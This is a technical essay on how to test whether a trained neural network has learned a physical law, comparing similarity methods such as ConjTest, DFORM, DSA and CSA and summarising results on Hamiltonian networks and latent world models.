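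The lowest note of a guitar string depends on how its ends are held. Both ends are normally fixed. If one could slide freely up and down, the lowest frequency would be half as high, although every short piece of the string away from the ends would obey the same equation. A network that had learned this equation perfectly from the middle of the string could not predict the lowest note from the equation alone.

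Another way to test a notion of equivalence is to combine two systems. If h₁ and h₂ are conjugacies for two systems that do not interact, applying each to its own system gives a conjugacy for the pair, because both leave time unchanged. Orbital equivalences do not combine like this. Suppose two planets do not noticeably attract each other, and one has an orbit four times as large as the other's. The inner planet goes round eight times in one year of the outer planet. If their oscillators run on the same clock s, they take 2π and 4π for half a cycle, which is one orbit, so the inner planet would go round only twice. No single change of time gives both planets the right timing. The network would get the shape of each orbit right but predict the wrong dates for when the planets line up.

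Interaction restricts h further. For example, suppose a weak coupling with energy εq₁q₂ joins two oscillators of frequency 1, with the first starting at rest at q₁ = 0 and the second at rest at q₂ = 1. The coupling accelerates the first at a rate of −ε. The quarter-turn matched the second oscillator perfectly when it was alone, but it gives the second a latent position of 0, so the same coupling rule predicts no acceleration. This excludes the quarter-turn even if no instrument reads the second oscillator, because the first responds to the second's position. The reversed energy H₁ − H₂ also passed while the oscillators were separate and failed once a spring joined them.

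A network trained on a single oscillator has no rule for coupling two latent states. If the investigator supplies the usual coupling, the experiment tests whether the network's variables play the roles of position and momentum, but not whether the network has learned the law of interaction. Testing that requires training the network on coupled systems, then evaluating it on coupling strengths it has not seen or on a system with a third oscillator.

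## Finding the coordinate change from data

Without an encoder to supply a candidate for h, an investigator has to search a family of maps for one that satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) on the available data. Most methods for doing this come from neuroscience, where researchers want to compare models of different brains but cannot tell which neuron in one animal corresponds to which in another. The methods do not all define sameness the same way, so two of them can give different results for the same pair of systems without either being wrong.

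### Testing a given map

ConjTest, which Dłotko and colleagues designed, tests a proposed h on two finite recordings. Let a₁, a₂, … be successive states of the first system and b₁, b₂, … successive states of the second. The difficulty is that h(aᵢ) almost never coincides with a recorded state of the second system, so nobody knows what the second system would do next from there. ConjTest uses the future of the nearest recorded state instead. For each aᵢ the steps are:

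1. Take the k recorded states closest to aᵢ, including aᵢ itself.
2. Follow each of them for t steps along the first recording, then apply h.
3. Go back to the same k states, apply h first, replace each result by the nearest b, and follow that b for t steps along the second recording.
4. Find the distance from each point in either set to the nearest point in the other, and keep the largest of these distances.

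The score is the average of these distances over all i, divided by the greatest distance between any two states in the second recording. If h is a semiconjugacy and the second recording eventually comes arbitrarily close to every state of a bounded state space, the score goes to zero as that recording gets longer. A single recording of a frictionless pendulum traces only one loop, so it can't come close to every state in the phase space. A weaker version of the theorem requires the second recording to pass close only to the translated states h(aᵢ), so an investigator can test the pendulum one loop at a time.

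One experiment used rotations of a circle, with angles measured in full turns. The first rotation turned by 0.1414 per step. A copy of it in a distorted coordinate scored 0.0 with the correct h. A rotation by an extra 0.02 per step scored 0.201 with an h that left every point unchanged. We would expect a score of 0.2, because after t = 5 steps the two routes end 0.1 of a turn apart, which is a fifth of half a turn, the largest possible distance on the circle.

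This score has two weaknesses. First, two rotations whose angles differ by 0.2 would score zero at t = 5, because after five steps they differ by exactly one full turn. Trying several values of t is therefore worthwhile. Second, a rotation by 0.1414 in the opposite direction would score about 0.83 with the unchanged h, even though a reflection of the circle turns one rotation into the other. A high score is therefore evidence only against the h that the investigator supplied.

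ConjTest gave the logistic and tent maps a score of 0.0 when it used the exact coordinate change h between them. It gave 0.017 to two recordings of the same logistic map from different starting states, and changing the map's parameter from 4 to 3.99 raised the score to 0.099. Dłotko and colleagues also tried two simpler tests that don't use h and instead pair states by their position in each recording. These tests gave 0.998 and 0.825 to the two recordings of the same map, so they failed to detect that both came from the same chaotic system.

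ConjTest can also pass a pair that it should reject. Dłotko and colleagues compared a recording of the three-variable Lorenz system with *delay vectors*, lists of several readings of one variable at regular intervals. Enough readings usually determine the full state, but a single reading does not. ConjTest still gave even single readings a perfect score of 0.0, because the readings came from the same run as the states and h was a table that paired each state with the reading taken at the same moment. The nearest b in step 3 was therefore always the right reading, so both routes ended at the same point. A modified score, ConjTest⁺, adds the other recorded states that lie equally close in step 3. It gave 0.330 for single readings and 0.024 for lists of three.

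The same mistake is easy to make with a network. Suppose the a's are physical states, the b's are their encodings, and h is the encoder. Then h(aᵢ) = bᵢ by construction, and the score is zero whatever the latent rule does, because the rule produced none of the b's. Testing the rule requires generating the second recording by running the rule on its own output.

For one-dimensional systems, Dłotko and colleagues also used ConjTest to search for h. They divided the unit square into a grid and represented the graph of an increasing h as a staircase of cells between opposite corners. A grid with a resolution of 21 allows about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ staircases, too many to check, so the search changed one cell at a time. At each step it took the best-scoring change, even if the score got worse, so that it could leave dead ends. It also avoided reversing recent changes. Starting from the poor guess h(x) =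 x⁵, with 500 states each from the logistic and tent maps, the search took 612 steps to find its best staircase, which was close to the exact translation.

### Aligning vector fields

For systems with many variables, Chen and colleagues learn h with a neural network. Their method, DFORM (2024, extended in 2025), searches for a *diffeomorphism*, an invertible map that is differentiable in both directions.

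Let the two systems be ẋ = v(x) and ẏ = w(y). To redraw the arrows of the first system in the state space of the second, pick a state y, find the state x = h⁻¹(y) that corresponds to it, and multiply the arrow at x by the matrix M of derivatives of h:

(h∗v)(y) = M(x) v(x), with x = h⁻¹(y).

The field h∗v is the *pushforward* of v.

DFORM looks for a smooth orbital equivalence, so the pushforward only has to point the same way as w. The method therefore scales both arrows to length 1 and penalises the squared distance between them,

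J(y) = (1/n) |h∗v/|h∗v| − w/|w||² = (2/n)(1 − cos φ),

where n is the number of dimensions and φ is the angle between the arrows. Because of the scaling, the loss is blind to speed. Chen and colleagues want this because it lets them match cycles with different periods. For a physical law it is usually a drawback. DFORM with its default setting would be right to call a linear oscillator a perfect match for a pendulum's swings, since the two are smoothly orbitally equivalent. Leaving out the scaling makes the loss zero only for a smooth conjugacy, and the published code includes this option.

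Chen and colleagues average the cosine of φ over states sampled in the second space. They also carry w back through h⁻¹, compare it with v, and average over states sampled in the first space. The smaller of the two averages is the *orbital similarity*. The investigator fixes both samples in advance. If the comparison used only the states that h produces, training could improve the score by squeezing those states into a region where the two fields already agree.

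The map combines a linear transformation and a shift with the flow of a learned vector field for one unit of time. The flow is always invertible because it can be run backwards. The linear part can turn a shape into its mirror image, which a flow cannot do. Training fits the linear part first and then both parts together, with a penalty that keeps the nonlinear deformation small.

Chen and colleagues first tested DFORM on pairs of random linear systems they knew to be equivalent. When a linear map related the two systems, a purely linear DFORM kept the alignment above 0.95 even in 128 dimensions. When the systems were topologically equivalent but needed a nonlinear map, the alignment mostly stayed above 0.8. In a further test in 16 dimensions, they varied how many directions grew and how many shrank. Pairs with the same numbers generally averaged above 0.8, and the alignment fell as the numbers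 diverged.

They did not test systems with purely imaginary eigenvalues in this comparison because such systems almost never arise at random. But all frictionless oscillators have such eigenvalues, and the earlier match between a frictionless oscillator and one with γ = 0.0001 would pass a threshold of 0.8.

Although the scores were high, the maps that DFORM found for the linear systems were generally very different from the ones that had generated the pairs. This is not a fault of the optimiser. If h is a conjugacy, then letting the first system run for a fixed time and applying h afterwards gives another conjugacy, because

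h(fˢ(fᵗ(x))) = h(fᵗ(fˢ(x))) = gᵗ(h(fˢ(x))).

Combining the coordinate change h with any symmetry of the motion gives another map that fits equally well. The oscillator's quarter-turn in the previous section is one such symmetry, since it is what the oscillator does in a quarter of a period. An alignment score alone therefore cannot establish which latent state stands for which physical state. The investigator needs the instrument readings, or the response to a push, to choose among the maps.

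Symmetries also cause some searches to settle on the wrong map. Chen and colleagues took recurrent networks with up to 128 units, transformed each with a random linear map, and used DFORM to find a map back to the original. The best of five runs usually aligned the networks' stable resting states well. The alignment was nearly perfect when the random map preserved lengths and angles, and the similarity was generally above 0.9 otherwise. But some of the other runs matched the dynamics near the origin and put the other resting states in the wrong places. Each network is almost linear near the origin, so infinitely many maps fit well there, and most of them fail further out.

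The nonlinear part of the map helped when the coordinate change was nonlinear. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the *Van der Pol oscillator*, in which friction damps large swings and amplifies small ones, so that every motion except rest settles into the same cycle. The cycle was nearly round in one version and strongly distorted in the other. A linear map reached an alignment of 0.904, and a nonlinear map reached 0.971.

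A diffeomorphism can connect only spaces of equal dimension, and a network's latent space often has more dimensions than the physical system. DFORM therefore has a version that compares a large system with a small template and requires only the first few transformed coordinates to follow the template. An exact match is a semiconjugacy from the large system onto the template, except that the timing may differ. Chen and colleagues applied this version to 30 models of human brain activity, each with 100 units, using a single stable cycle as the template. The models known from simulation to have a stable cycle scored above about 0.8, and most of the others scored below that. Some models without a stable cycle also scored high, apparently because their behavior visually resembled a cycle.

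### Aligning trajectories

*Dynamical Archetype Analysis* (Ságodi and Park, 2025) compares whole trajectories instead of arrows. Ságodi and Park start with a small library of idealised systems, or archetypes, and find the one that best reproduces a recording. The library contains a single resting state, a pair of stable resting states, a line of resting states, a ring of resting states and a cycle.

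Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be a recording and gⁱ the archetype's motion for i recording intervals. The method translates the first observation into the archetype's state space, lets the archetype run, translates the result back and compares it with the observation made at the same moment:

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ |xᵢ − h(gⁱ(h⁻¹(x₀)))|².

Here h maps archetype states to observed states. The loss is zero if h is a conjugacy on the recorded states for the length of the recording. The loss therefore depends on timing, although the method can adjust parameters of the archetype, such as the speed of its cycle. Unlike DFORM, the method does not need the vector field, so it works when only a recording of the system is available.

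A second number, the integral of |M(x) − 1| over the state space, measures how far h is from the identity map. Here M is the matrix of derivatives of h, and 1 is the identity matrix. Ságodi and Park report both numbers because a worse fit with a map close to the identity may be more informative than a better fit with a map far from it. This is one way to address how much to restrict the maps, but the second number depends on the units. Converting metres to centimetres gives M = 100 times the identity, which counts as a large distortion unless the investigator corrects for scale first.

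They tested the method on a ring of resting states that they deformed in two ways. Bending the ring smoothly left it conjugate to the original, and the measured complexity of h rose with the bending. Adding a small random vector field broke the ring into isolated resting states, which destroys conjugacy at once, but the loss grew only gradually because a state on the broken ring drifts so slowly that, over the length of the recording, it is hard to distinguish from one at rest. The method therefore avoids rejecting near-perfect copies, but for the same reason it can't detect very slight friction in a short recording.

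In a wider test, the method matched three kinds of oscillator to the cycle and several distorted rings to the ring. The library did not include a system with two separate lines of resting states, and the method matched that system to the pair of resting states. Ságodi and Park add that if every archetype fits badly, either the library lacks the right one or the family of maps is too limited to reveal the match.

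### Comparing Koopman matrices

*Dynamical Similarity Analysis*, or DSA, avoids searching for h at all. Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It relies on the *Koopman operator*, which acts on measurements instead of states. If u is a measurement, such as position or the square of the speed, the operator turns it into the same measurement one step later:

(Ku)(x) = u(f(x)).

The operator is linear even when f is not, because advancing the sum of two measurements by one step gives the same result as advancing each measurement and then adding them. Suppose f halves x each step. The measurement x becomes x/2 and x² becomes x²/4, so both are eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues ½ and ¼.

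Conjugate systems have the same eigenvalues. If u(g(y)) = λu(y) for every y and h is a conjugacy, then u(h(f(x))) = u(g(h(x))) = λu(h(x)), so u∘h is an eigenfunction of the first system with the same λ. But the set of eigenvalues depends on which measurements we allow. With smooth measurements, the eigenvalues of the halving map are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, while those of a map that divides by three are 1, ⅓, ⅑ and so on. If we allow any continuous measurement, |x|ˢ is an eigenfunction for every positive s, and both maps have every number between 0 and 1 as an eigenvalue. The two maps are topologically conjugate but not smoothly conjugate, so continuous measurements give the right answer for topological conjugacy and smooth measurements give the right answer for smooth conjugacy.

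A computer has to work with a finite list of measurements. DSA builds one from delay vectors, keeps the r combinations of readings that vary most, and fits a matrix that advances them by one step. This gives a matrix F for the first system and G for the second. The distance between the systems is

d(F, G) = min |G − QFQ⁻¹|,

where the minimum runs over all *orthogonal* matrices Q, those that rotate or reflect without changing lengths, and the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

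The result depends on r, and the search for Q is slow. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. Its method, fastDSA, sets r automatically by discarding components no larger than noise would produce. On readings of a three-variable Lorenz system spread over 128 channels, this rule recovered the correct value, 3, at moderate noise levels. The paper also offers three faster ways to find Q, which still seek an orthogonal match between the two matrices but do less work to keep Q exactly orthogonal at every stage.

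### Why an orthogonal match is the wrong test

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that conjugacy requires a different kind of match. Let Φ(x) be the column of measurements for the first system and Ψ(y) the column for the second, and suppose for the moment that the matrices are exact, so that Φ(f(x)) = FΦ(x) and Ψ(g(y)) = GΨ(y). If h is a conjugacy, each measurement of the second system becomes a measurement of the first when we apply it to h(x). Let P be the matrix that expresses these translated measurements in terms of the first list, Ψ(h(x)) = PΦ(x). Then

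GPΦ(x) = GΨ(h(x)) = Ψ(g(h(x))) = Ψ(h(f(x))) = PΦ(f(x)) = PFΦ(x).

This holds for every x, so

PF = GP.

If P is invertible, G = PFP⁻¹, which looks like DSA's formula. Unlike the matrix in DSA, P has to come from a map of states and need not be orthogonal.

The disguised oscillator from the first section shows the second point. Use the coordinates themselves as measurements, q and p for one system and u = q + p and v = p for the other. For a quarter-period, the three matrices, with rows in brackets, are

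F = [(0, 1), (−1, 0)],  G = [(−1, 2), (−1, 1)],  P = [(1, 1), (0, 1)].

PF and GP both equal [(−1, 1), (−1, 0)], as required. F is a rotation of the plane, so conjugating it by an orthogonal Q can only leave it unchanged or reverse its direction. The smallest difference DSA can find is |G − F| = √3 ≈ 1.73, which is larger than |F| ≈ 1.41. DSA would therefore report a large difference between an oscillator and the same oscillator in other coordinates.

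Rescaling can repair this example. If both recordings cover the same states and we replace each pair of coordinates with linear combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two new pairs differ only by a rotation or reflection. More generally, Godara and colleagues show that with complete lists of orthonormal measurements, P is orthogonal exactly when h preserves the weights used to average over states. If all regions of equal volume have equal weight, h must preserve volume. Canonical transformations preserve volume, but most smooth conjugacies, including y = 2x, do not. Finite lists add another problem, because a nonlinear h usually turns the measurements on one list into functions that no linear combination of the other list can express.

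DSA can also make the opposite error and accept a Q that no map of states could produce. For example, suppose the two measurements on the interval from −1 to 1 are a constant and a multiple of x. Swapping them is an orthogonal operation, but relabelling the states can't turn a constant measurement into one that varies.

This problem remains even if we know the Koopman operators perfectly. An example is the Bernoulli shifts of a fair coin and a fair three-sided die, with records that extend infinitely into the past and future. Any measurement of the coin record is a sum of a constant and products of zero-average functions of individual tosses. The shift turns a product that involves tosses 1 and 4 into the same product for tosses 2 and 5, then 3 and 6. These products therefore form endless chains, and the Koopman operator moves each product to the next place in its chain. The die's measurements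 also consist of a constant and endless chains. Both systems have countably infinitely many chains, so we can pair the coin's chains with the die's, and this pairing matches the two Koopman operators exactly.

The two systems are not conjugate, because the coin's shift has two fixed points and the die's has three. They are also not isomorphic in Ornstein's looser sense, because their entropies are ln 2 and ln 3. The Koopman spectrum is therefore an incomplete invariant, since systems can share it without being conjugate. Godara and colleagues prove this for a slight variation in which each system also has a bit that never changes, which doubles the fixed points to four and six.

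### Restricting the match to maps of states

The remedy that Godara and colleagues propose, *Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis* or CSA, puts h back into the search. The investigator chooses a family of candidate maps with an adjustable parameter θ. For each θ, the method applies the map to sample states and finds the matrix P by least squares, so that PΦ(x) is as close as possible to Ψ(h(x)). It then computes

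|PF − GP| / |P|

and keeps the smallest value over all θ. P need not be square, so the two lists of measurements can have different lengths.

The main tests used ten logistic maps kx(1 − x), with k between 2 and 4. The first test computed the distance between every pair of maps, using the same measurements for both. The second repeated this with different measurements for each map in a pair, 25 sine and cosine waves for one and 25 polynomials for the other. A method that responds only to the dynamics should give the same pattern of distances both times. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA.

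These results are good evidence that DSA depends on the choice of measurements, but they are no evidence that CSA could find an unknown h. The states were the same on both sides, so the correct h was the identity, and Godara and colleagues had given CSA a family that contained it. Each method's reference distances also came from that method, so the correlation measures consistency and would not expose an error that occurred in both rounds.

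Another test warped one copy of each logistic map with x + θ sin(πx). As θ rose to 0.3, DSA's correlation fell below 0.5, while CSA's stayed near 1 and CSA recovered approximately the right θ. CSA was again searching the same family of coordinate changes that had produced the warp. A further test used delay vectors, DSA's usual setting, on maps that contract steadily towards a point. As the warp changed, CSA's distance stayed below about 0.08, while DSA's, divided by √r, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. CSA needed the maps' formulas here because it has to compute delay vectors from arbitrary starting states. A trained network meets this requirement, since an investigator can run its latent rule from any state.

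| Method | What it needs | What it searches | What a perfect score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConjTest | Two recordings and a proposed h | Nothing, except in its one-dimensional extension | h commutes with the recorded motion |
| DFORM | Two vector fields | Diffeomorphisms | Smooth orbital equivalence on the sampled states |
| Dynamical Archetype Analysis | A recording and a library of systems | Diffeomorphisms and the archetype's parameters | Conjugacy on the recorded states for the length of the recording |
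| DSA and fastDSA | Two recordings | Orthogonal matrices | The fitted matrices differ by a rotation or reflection |
| CSA | Two fitted matrices, their measurements and a family of maps | The maps in that family | A map in the family satisfies PF = GP for the fitted matrices |

### How errors grow in an approximate match

No method gets a perfect score on real networks, so h(f(x)) and g(h(x)) differ slightly. Suppose they differ by at most δ, and one step of g multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. Let the error after n steps, eₙ, be the distance between h(fⁿ(x)) and gⁿ(h(x)).

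The next error has two sources. The latest step adds a new mismatch of at most δ, and g stretches the old error by at most L. Therefore

eₙ₊₁ ≤ δ + Leₙ.

The error starts at zero, so after n steps it is at most δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), which for L ≠ 1 is

eₙ ≤ δ(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

With δ = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the bound after 50 steps is about 1.16. If the state space is about 1 wide, this bound guarantees nothing, even though the match is accurate to one part in a thousand at each step. The bound stays below 0.1 for 25 steps. Halving δ extends this only to 31 steps, because the errors compound.

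If L = 1, the bound is nδ, or 0.05 after 50 steps. If L is below 1, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds δ/(1 − L), which is 0.01 for L = 0.9. A match with a strongly damped system can therefore stay accurate indefinitely. The logistic map 4x(1 − x) stretches some distances almost fourfold, so its bound exceeds the width of the interval in six steps. Ságodi and Park use the corresponding bound for continuous time. If two vector fields differ by at most ε, and the vectors at nearby points differ by at most L times the distance between the points, the trajectories are at most ε(eᴸᵗ − 1)/L apart after a time t.

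The bound can be far larger than the true error, and how much larger depends on the coordinates. In q and p, a quarter-period of the oscillator is a rotation, so L = 1. In u and v, the same step can stretch a distance by a factor of 2.62. For δ = 0.001, the bound after 50 steps is then about 5 × 10¹⁷, while the true error stays below 0.1. Two quarter-periods only reverse the sign of every coordinate, so each step undoes the stretching from the one before. When both systems can be run, measuring the error over many steps is better than inferring it from δ and L.

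Both δ and the error must also be measured relative to a scale. Shrinking all latent coordinates by a factor of a thousand makes δ a thousand times smaller without improving the match. ConjTest and CSA therefore divide by a typical size. They also report averages or totals, while the bound requires the largest mismatch anywhere. A pendulum network could have a tiny average mismatch and still err badly near the upright state, where a small error determines whether the weight falls back or goes over the top.

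### What a failed search shows

When a search finds no good h, the family being searched may not contain one. For the oscillator, DSA's value of √3 is the exact minimum over all orthogonal matrices, so further searching would not lower it, even though the two matrices describe the same oscillator. Similarly, a search restricted to diffeomorphisms could never exactly match the logistic and tent maps, which are only topologically conjugate.

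Even if the family contains h, the optimiser can miss it. Chen and colleagues kept the best of three or five runs in many of their experiments because single runs got stuck. The data may also be the problem. Recordings of narrow swings from one pendulum and wide swings from another have no states in common, so even the correct h can't match one set to the other. Finally, the penalties that keep the map simple may exclude a correct but complicated h.

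Searching a larger family of maps h reduces these risks but makes false matches more likely, as happened with the random language models. Ruling out every h requires an invariant that differs between the two systems.

A failed search can still be evidence against a conjugacy if the investigator knows how often the method finds one that exists. To estimate this rate, the investigator can transform the true law with randomly chosen coordinate changes of realistic complexity, record data from the transformed systems under the same conditions as the network, and count how often the search recovers a match. Suppose that a conjugacy to the network seemed as likely as not beforehand, and that the search never reports a false one. A failed search then lowers the probability of a conjugacy from 50% to about 9% if the method succeeds on 90% of the transformed laws, but only to 41% if it succeeds on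 30%. The estimated rate may not apply to the network, because its coordinates may be unlike any that the investigator tried.

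## What tests on trained networks have found

Most experiments on trained networks measure forecast accuracy or reward. Fewer have tested for a canonical match, a conjugacy or an invariant. In several of these, a network that forecast or controlled a system well failed the stricter test.

### Canonical tests

Higgins and colleagues designed SyMetric in 2021 for networks that are trained on videos of a mechanical system and learn their own Hamiltonian. They mainly studied the *Hamiltonian Generative Network*. *Which priors matter?* (Botev, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021) describes a general version. An encoder turns a few frames into latent positions Q and momenta P. Two small networks compute a kinetic energy T(P) and a potential energy V(Q), and Hamilton's equations with K = T + V advance the latent state in time. A decoder generates each frame from Q alone.

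SyMetric yields two numbers for the fitted map from latent states to true positions and momenta. R² is the share of the variation in the true state that the fitted map recovers. The symplecticity error measures how far the map's Jacobian M is from satisfying

MΩMᵀ = Ω.

The latent space often has more dimensions than the physical one, so M need not be square, and the Ω on the left is then larger than the one on the right. For a single pendulum with true position q and momentum p, the condition becomes

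Σᵢ (∂q/∂Qᵢ · ∂p/∂Pᵢ − ∂q/∂Pᵢ · ∂p/∂Qᵢ) = 1,

where the sum runs over the latent pairs. Spare pairs that the map ignores contribute nothing. A network passes only if R² is above one threshold and the symplecticity error is below another, so the result is a yes or a no.

The meaning of a pass depends on how the latent states were obtained. In this kind of network, the encoder supplies one state per video and the learned Hamiltonian produces the rest. If the map fits the produced states at every later time, running the latent rule and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the physical law. A high R² alone is therefore evidence of a semiconjugacy on the sampled motions. If the map is also symplectic, the two energies must agree, apart from terms that depend only on the spare variables, so a pass is evidence of canonical equivalence. If the investigator instead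 encoded every moment of the video separately and fitted the map to those states, the learned Hamiltonian would not affect the score, and a pass would show only that the encoder's variables pair up like positions and momenta.

Higgins and colleagues used their measures to improve the network and tested the improved version on 13 datasets. It passed on only two, both of which showed a weight on a spring. It failed on the pendulum even though it predicted the pendulum's motion well.

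This failure does not prove that the network had the wrong law, because a network of this design can contain the pendulum's law exactly and still fail. Let s = √(1 − ½ cos q). Choose a latent position Q with dq/dQ = s and a latent momentum P with p = 2s tan(P/2), and take the Hamiltonian

K = −4 ln cos(P/2) + 2 ln(1 − ½ cos q).

Hamilton's equations give Q̇ = 2 tan(P/2), so q̇ = sQ̇ = p. They also give ṗ = −sin q, and together these two equations describe the pendulum's motion at every energy. K is a function of P plus a function of Q, and the picture depends on Q alone, so the design allows this solution. But the determinant of M is 1 + H/2, where H is the pendulum's true energy. The determinant rises from ½ when the pendulum hangs at rest to 3/2 at the borderline between swinging and spinning, so no change of units can make it constant.

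The trained network may not have done this. It may have learned a slightly wrong law, or the fitted map may have been too simple to reveal a correct one. Comparing periods at several amplitudes would help distinguish these cases, because the Hamiltonian K above gives exactly the right period for every swing.

A companion benchmark from the same research group scored forecasts instead. Botev and colleagues built 17 datasets, ranging from a weight on a spring to a liquid of 16 particles. Each network inferred a state from five frames and learned to reproduce the next 60. In the test it continued for between 256 and 1,000 steps, and its score was the fraction of that time before the squared error of its pictures exceeded 0.025. The researchers preferred this score to average error because a network that learns the right motion but starts it at the wrong phase, which would not rule out a conjugacy,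 can have a higher average error than one that draws only black frames.

The network that did best on average was a *neural ODE*, which has no Hamiltonian and outputs the rate of change of the latent state directly. It was trained to predict both forwards and backwards in time. On two bodies attracting each other by gravity it scored 0.99, while the Hamiltonian network and a counterpart built on Lagrangian mechanics both scored below 0.35. Botev and colleagues think that a network with a score near 1 has probably recovered the underlying dynamics. The test supports this to some extent because it runs past the times seen in training. If the latent state only tracked time and the decoder had memorised a picture for each moment, the network would have no pictures for those later times. But a neural ODE has no momenta of its own, so its score is not evidence for or against a canonical match.

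Other networks, like Hamilton–Jacobi Networks, have the canonical structure built in. *Reveal normal form structure for nonlinear map in accelerator beam physics* (2026) describes one for particle accelerators, where a map takes a particle's state to its state one turn of the ring later. A symplectic encoder changes the coordinates, the network rotates each of the two position–momentum pairs, and a decoder changes the coordinates back. The rotations leave two actions fixed, so the network cannot represent motion in which action passes from one pair to the other. A good fit is therefore evidence that the true map nearly conserves two such actions on the sampled states. It does not independently test the coordinate change, because the network can match the true map only through a change of this kind.

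The learned accelerator map is also only approximately symplectic, because the network computes the rotation angles from the whole state. In action–angle variables, one turn adds the rotation angle μ to the angle θ and leaves the action unchanged. The determinant of this step is 1 + ∂μ/∂θ, which equals 1 only if μ depends only on the action. With two action–angle pairs, the two rotation angles must also be the derivatives of a single function of the actions. Building that function into the network would make the map exactly symplectic.

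### Faithful world models

The test that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied to latent world models is a test of conjugacy, and it includes pushes. A motor acts on the pendulum, the cart or the arm, and the latent rule F receives the same action a as the physical system G. A faithful model has to satisfy

h(G(x, a)) = F(h(x), a)

for every state x and every action, and h must still be one-to-one. Here h consists of drawing the state as a picture and then encoding the picture, with earlier frames included where one is not enough. The definition has no symplectic condition, and these models do not supply a Hamiltonian that could be compared with the true one.

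*Latent rollout consistency* measures how closely the equation holds. The researcher encodes the start of an episode, applies the latent rule repeatedly with the recorded actions, and compares the result with the encoding of what actually happened. The score is an R² across episodes, with 100% for perfect agreement and 0% for a model that does no better than always predicting the average latent state.

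An encoder that discards part of the state, such as one of two independent pendulums, can also score 100%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore trained state decoders, small networks with two hidden layers that try to recover each physical quantity from the latent state, and tested them on episodes held out from the decoders' training. Accurate decoding shows that the latent state contains most of the information, but it does not prove that h is one-to-one, since two slightly different states could still map to the same latent state.

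The three tasks were to swing up a pendulum, to swing up a pole by moving a cart, and to bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Each task was tested on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random pushes. On the cart and pole, all three designs predicted well when given the true state as input, with consistencies of 95.2% to 100% ten steps ahead. When given pixels instead, DreamerV3 fell to 63.8% and TD-MPC2 to 29.6%. LeWM still reached 96.7% but did not solve the task.

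The version of LeWM that received the true state is an exception to the general finding that no design solved its task by faithful modelling. It solved the cart and pole task and reached 99.9% consistency 30 steps ahead, but it did not have to infer velocities from pictures. When the experimenters gave the pixel version of TD-MPC2 the true velocities, its consistency ten steps ahead rose from 29.6% to 80.8%.

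In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the networks' picture inputs with the five numbers that describe the cart and pole, passed through up to three layers of an invertible nonlinear map. The input then contained the whole state, and the physical law translated by the same map was a correct law in the new coordinates. LeWM solved the task with no layers or one layer and failed with two or three. It failed because it did not find a usable set of coordinates or the law in them, even though the input had all the necessary information.

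A correct latent law can still have low consistency. In a staged test, experimenters gave a planner the exact law of the cart and pole and added noise only to the encoder. Consistency collapsed because the law amplified small errors in the starting state, yet the decoders still worked well and the reward could stay high. The score evaluates a latent law together with the network's own encoder, which is the only h tested, so a law that scores poorly might still match the physics under another h.

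Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider checked whether the score means roughly the same thing in different latent spaces. They decoded the predicted latent states into physical states and measured the errors there. Across models and tasks, the score and these physical errors had a rank correlation of 0.81.

Reward predicted consistency poorly in a single large TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 control tasks with the true states as input. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and consistency 30 steps ahead was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. On several tasks, including most of those with a walking figure, the model earned nearly the maximum reward while its consistency was close to zero.

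A further experiment suggests how this can happen. TD-MPC2 also learns to estimate the value of a state and to propose actions, so it can act well without looking far ahead. When the experimenters removed these parts and planned with the latent rule alone, the pixel models earned only about 550 out of a possible 1,000 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart and pole, compared with around 900 on both for the complete controller. Planning with the latent rule alone still worked on the arm, but looking one step ahead was enough for that task.

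### world2vec

*world2vec*, from the same group, changes the training to make the latent rule more faithful. The network learns the rate of change of the latent state instead of the next state. Training also compares whole rollouts of 10 to 40 steps with the encodings of the actual observations, so errors that build up over many steps directly affect the training. To stop the encoder from collapsing, one version (SIGReg) pushes the latent states towards a bell-shaped distribution, and the other (DCL) pushes the encodings of different observations apart.

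Schmidt and colleagues compared both versions with the three earlier designs and with two baselines that train on single steps. All the models learned from pixels. The first three columns are percentages averaged over the tasks.

| Network | Agreement between training runs | Rollout consistency at 1 s | Retrieval accuracy at 1 s | Reward, pendulum | Reward, arm | Reward, cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
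| DreamerV3 | 43.4 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 87.5 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 99.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| One-step baseline, SIGReg | 77.4 | 37.4 | 20.3 | 12 | 87 | 201 |
| One-step baseline, DCL | 88.3 | 51.2 | 11.1 | 3 | 104 | 154 |
| world2vec, SIGReg | 96.9 | 96.1 | 67.9 | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec, DCL | 95.5 | 97.7 | 70.7 | 826 | 895 | 232 |

Retrieval accuracy is how often the encoding closest to the prediction belongs to the true future observation rather than to one of 512 others. It is harder to inflate by collapse, because a model that gives many observations nearly the same latent state can't pick out the right one.

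LeWM's zero for rollout consistency is partly due to a mismatch between training and test data. On the arm, the table uses a LeWM model trained on different recordings from the test data. When Schmidt and colleagues retrained it on recordings like those in the test, its consistency on the arm rose to 95.2%, but its reward fell to 21 and it reached only 14.7% of nearby goals. Their explanation is that the test episodes contain random pushes, while a planner tries action sequences that lead to rarely seen states. A latent rule can thus match the physics well on one set of states and poorly on the states a task requires.

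The cart and pole results show why rollout consistency needs a second measure. In a separate comparison of training lengths, the SIGReg version of world2vec reached 88.9% consistency on this task, with 97.2% agreement between training runs, but decoders recovered only 38.9% of the variation in the physical state. The latent rule predicted its own variables well, but those variables seem to have left out much of the motion. This resembles an approximate semiconjugacy from the physical system onto a smaller one. On the pendulum, the same version had a consistency of 90.2% and a decoding score of 98.3%, which is much better evidence of an approximate conjugacy.

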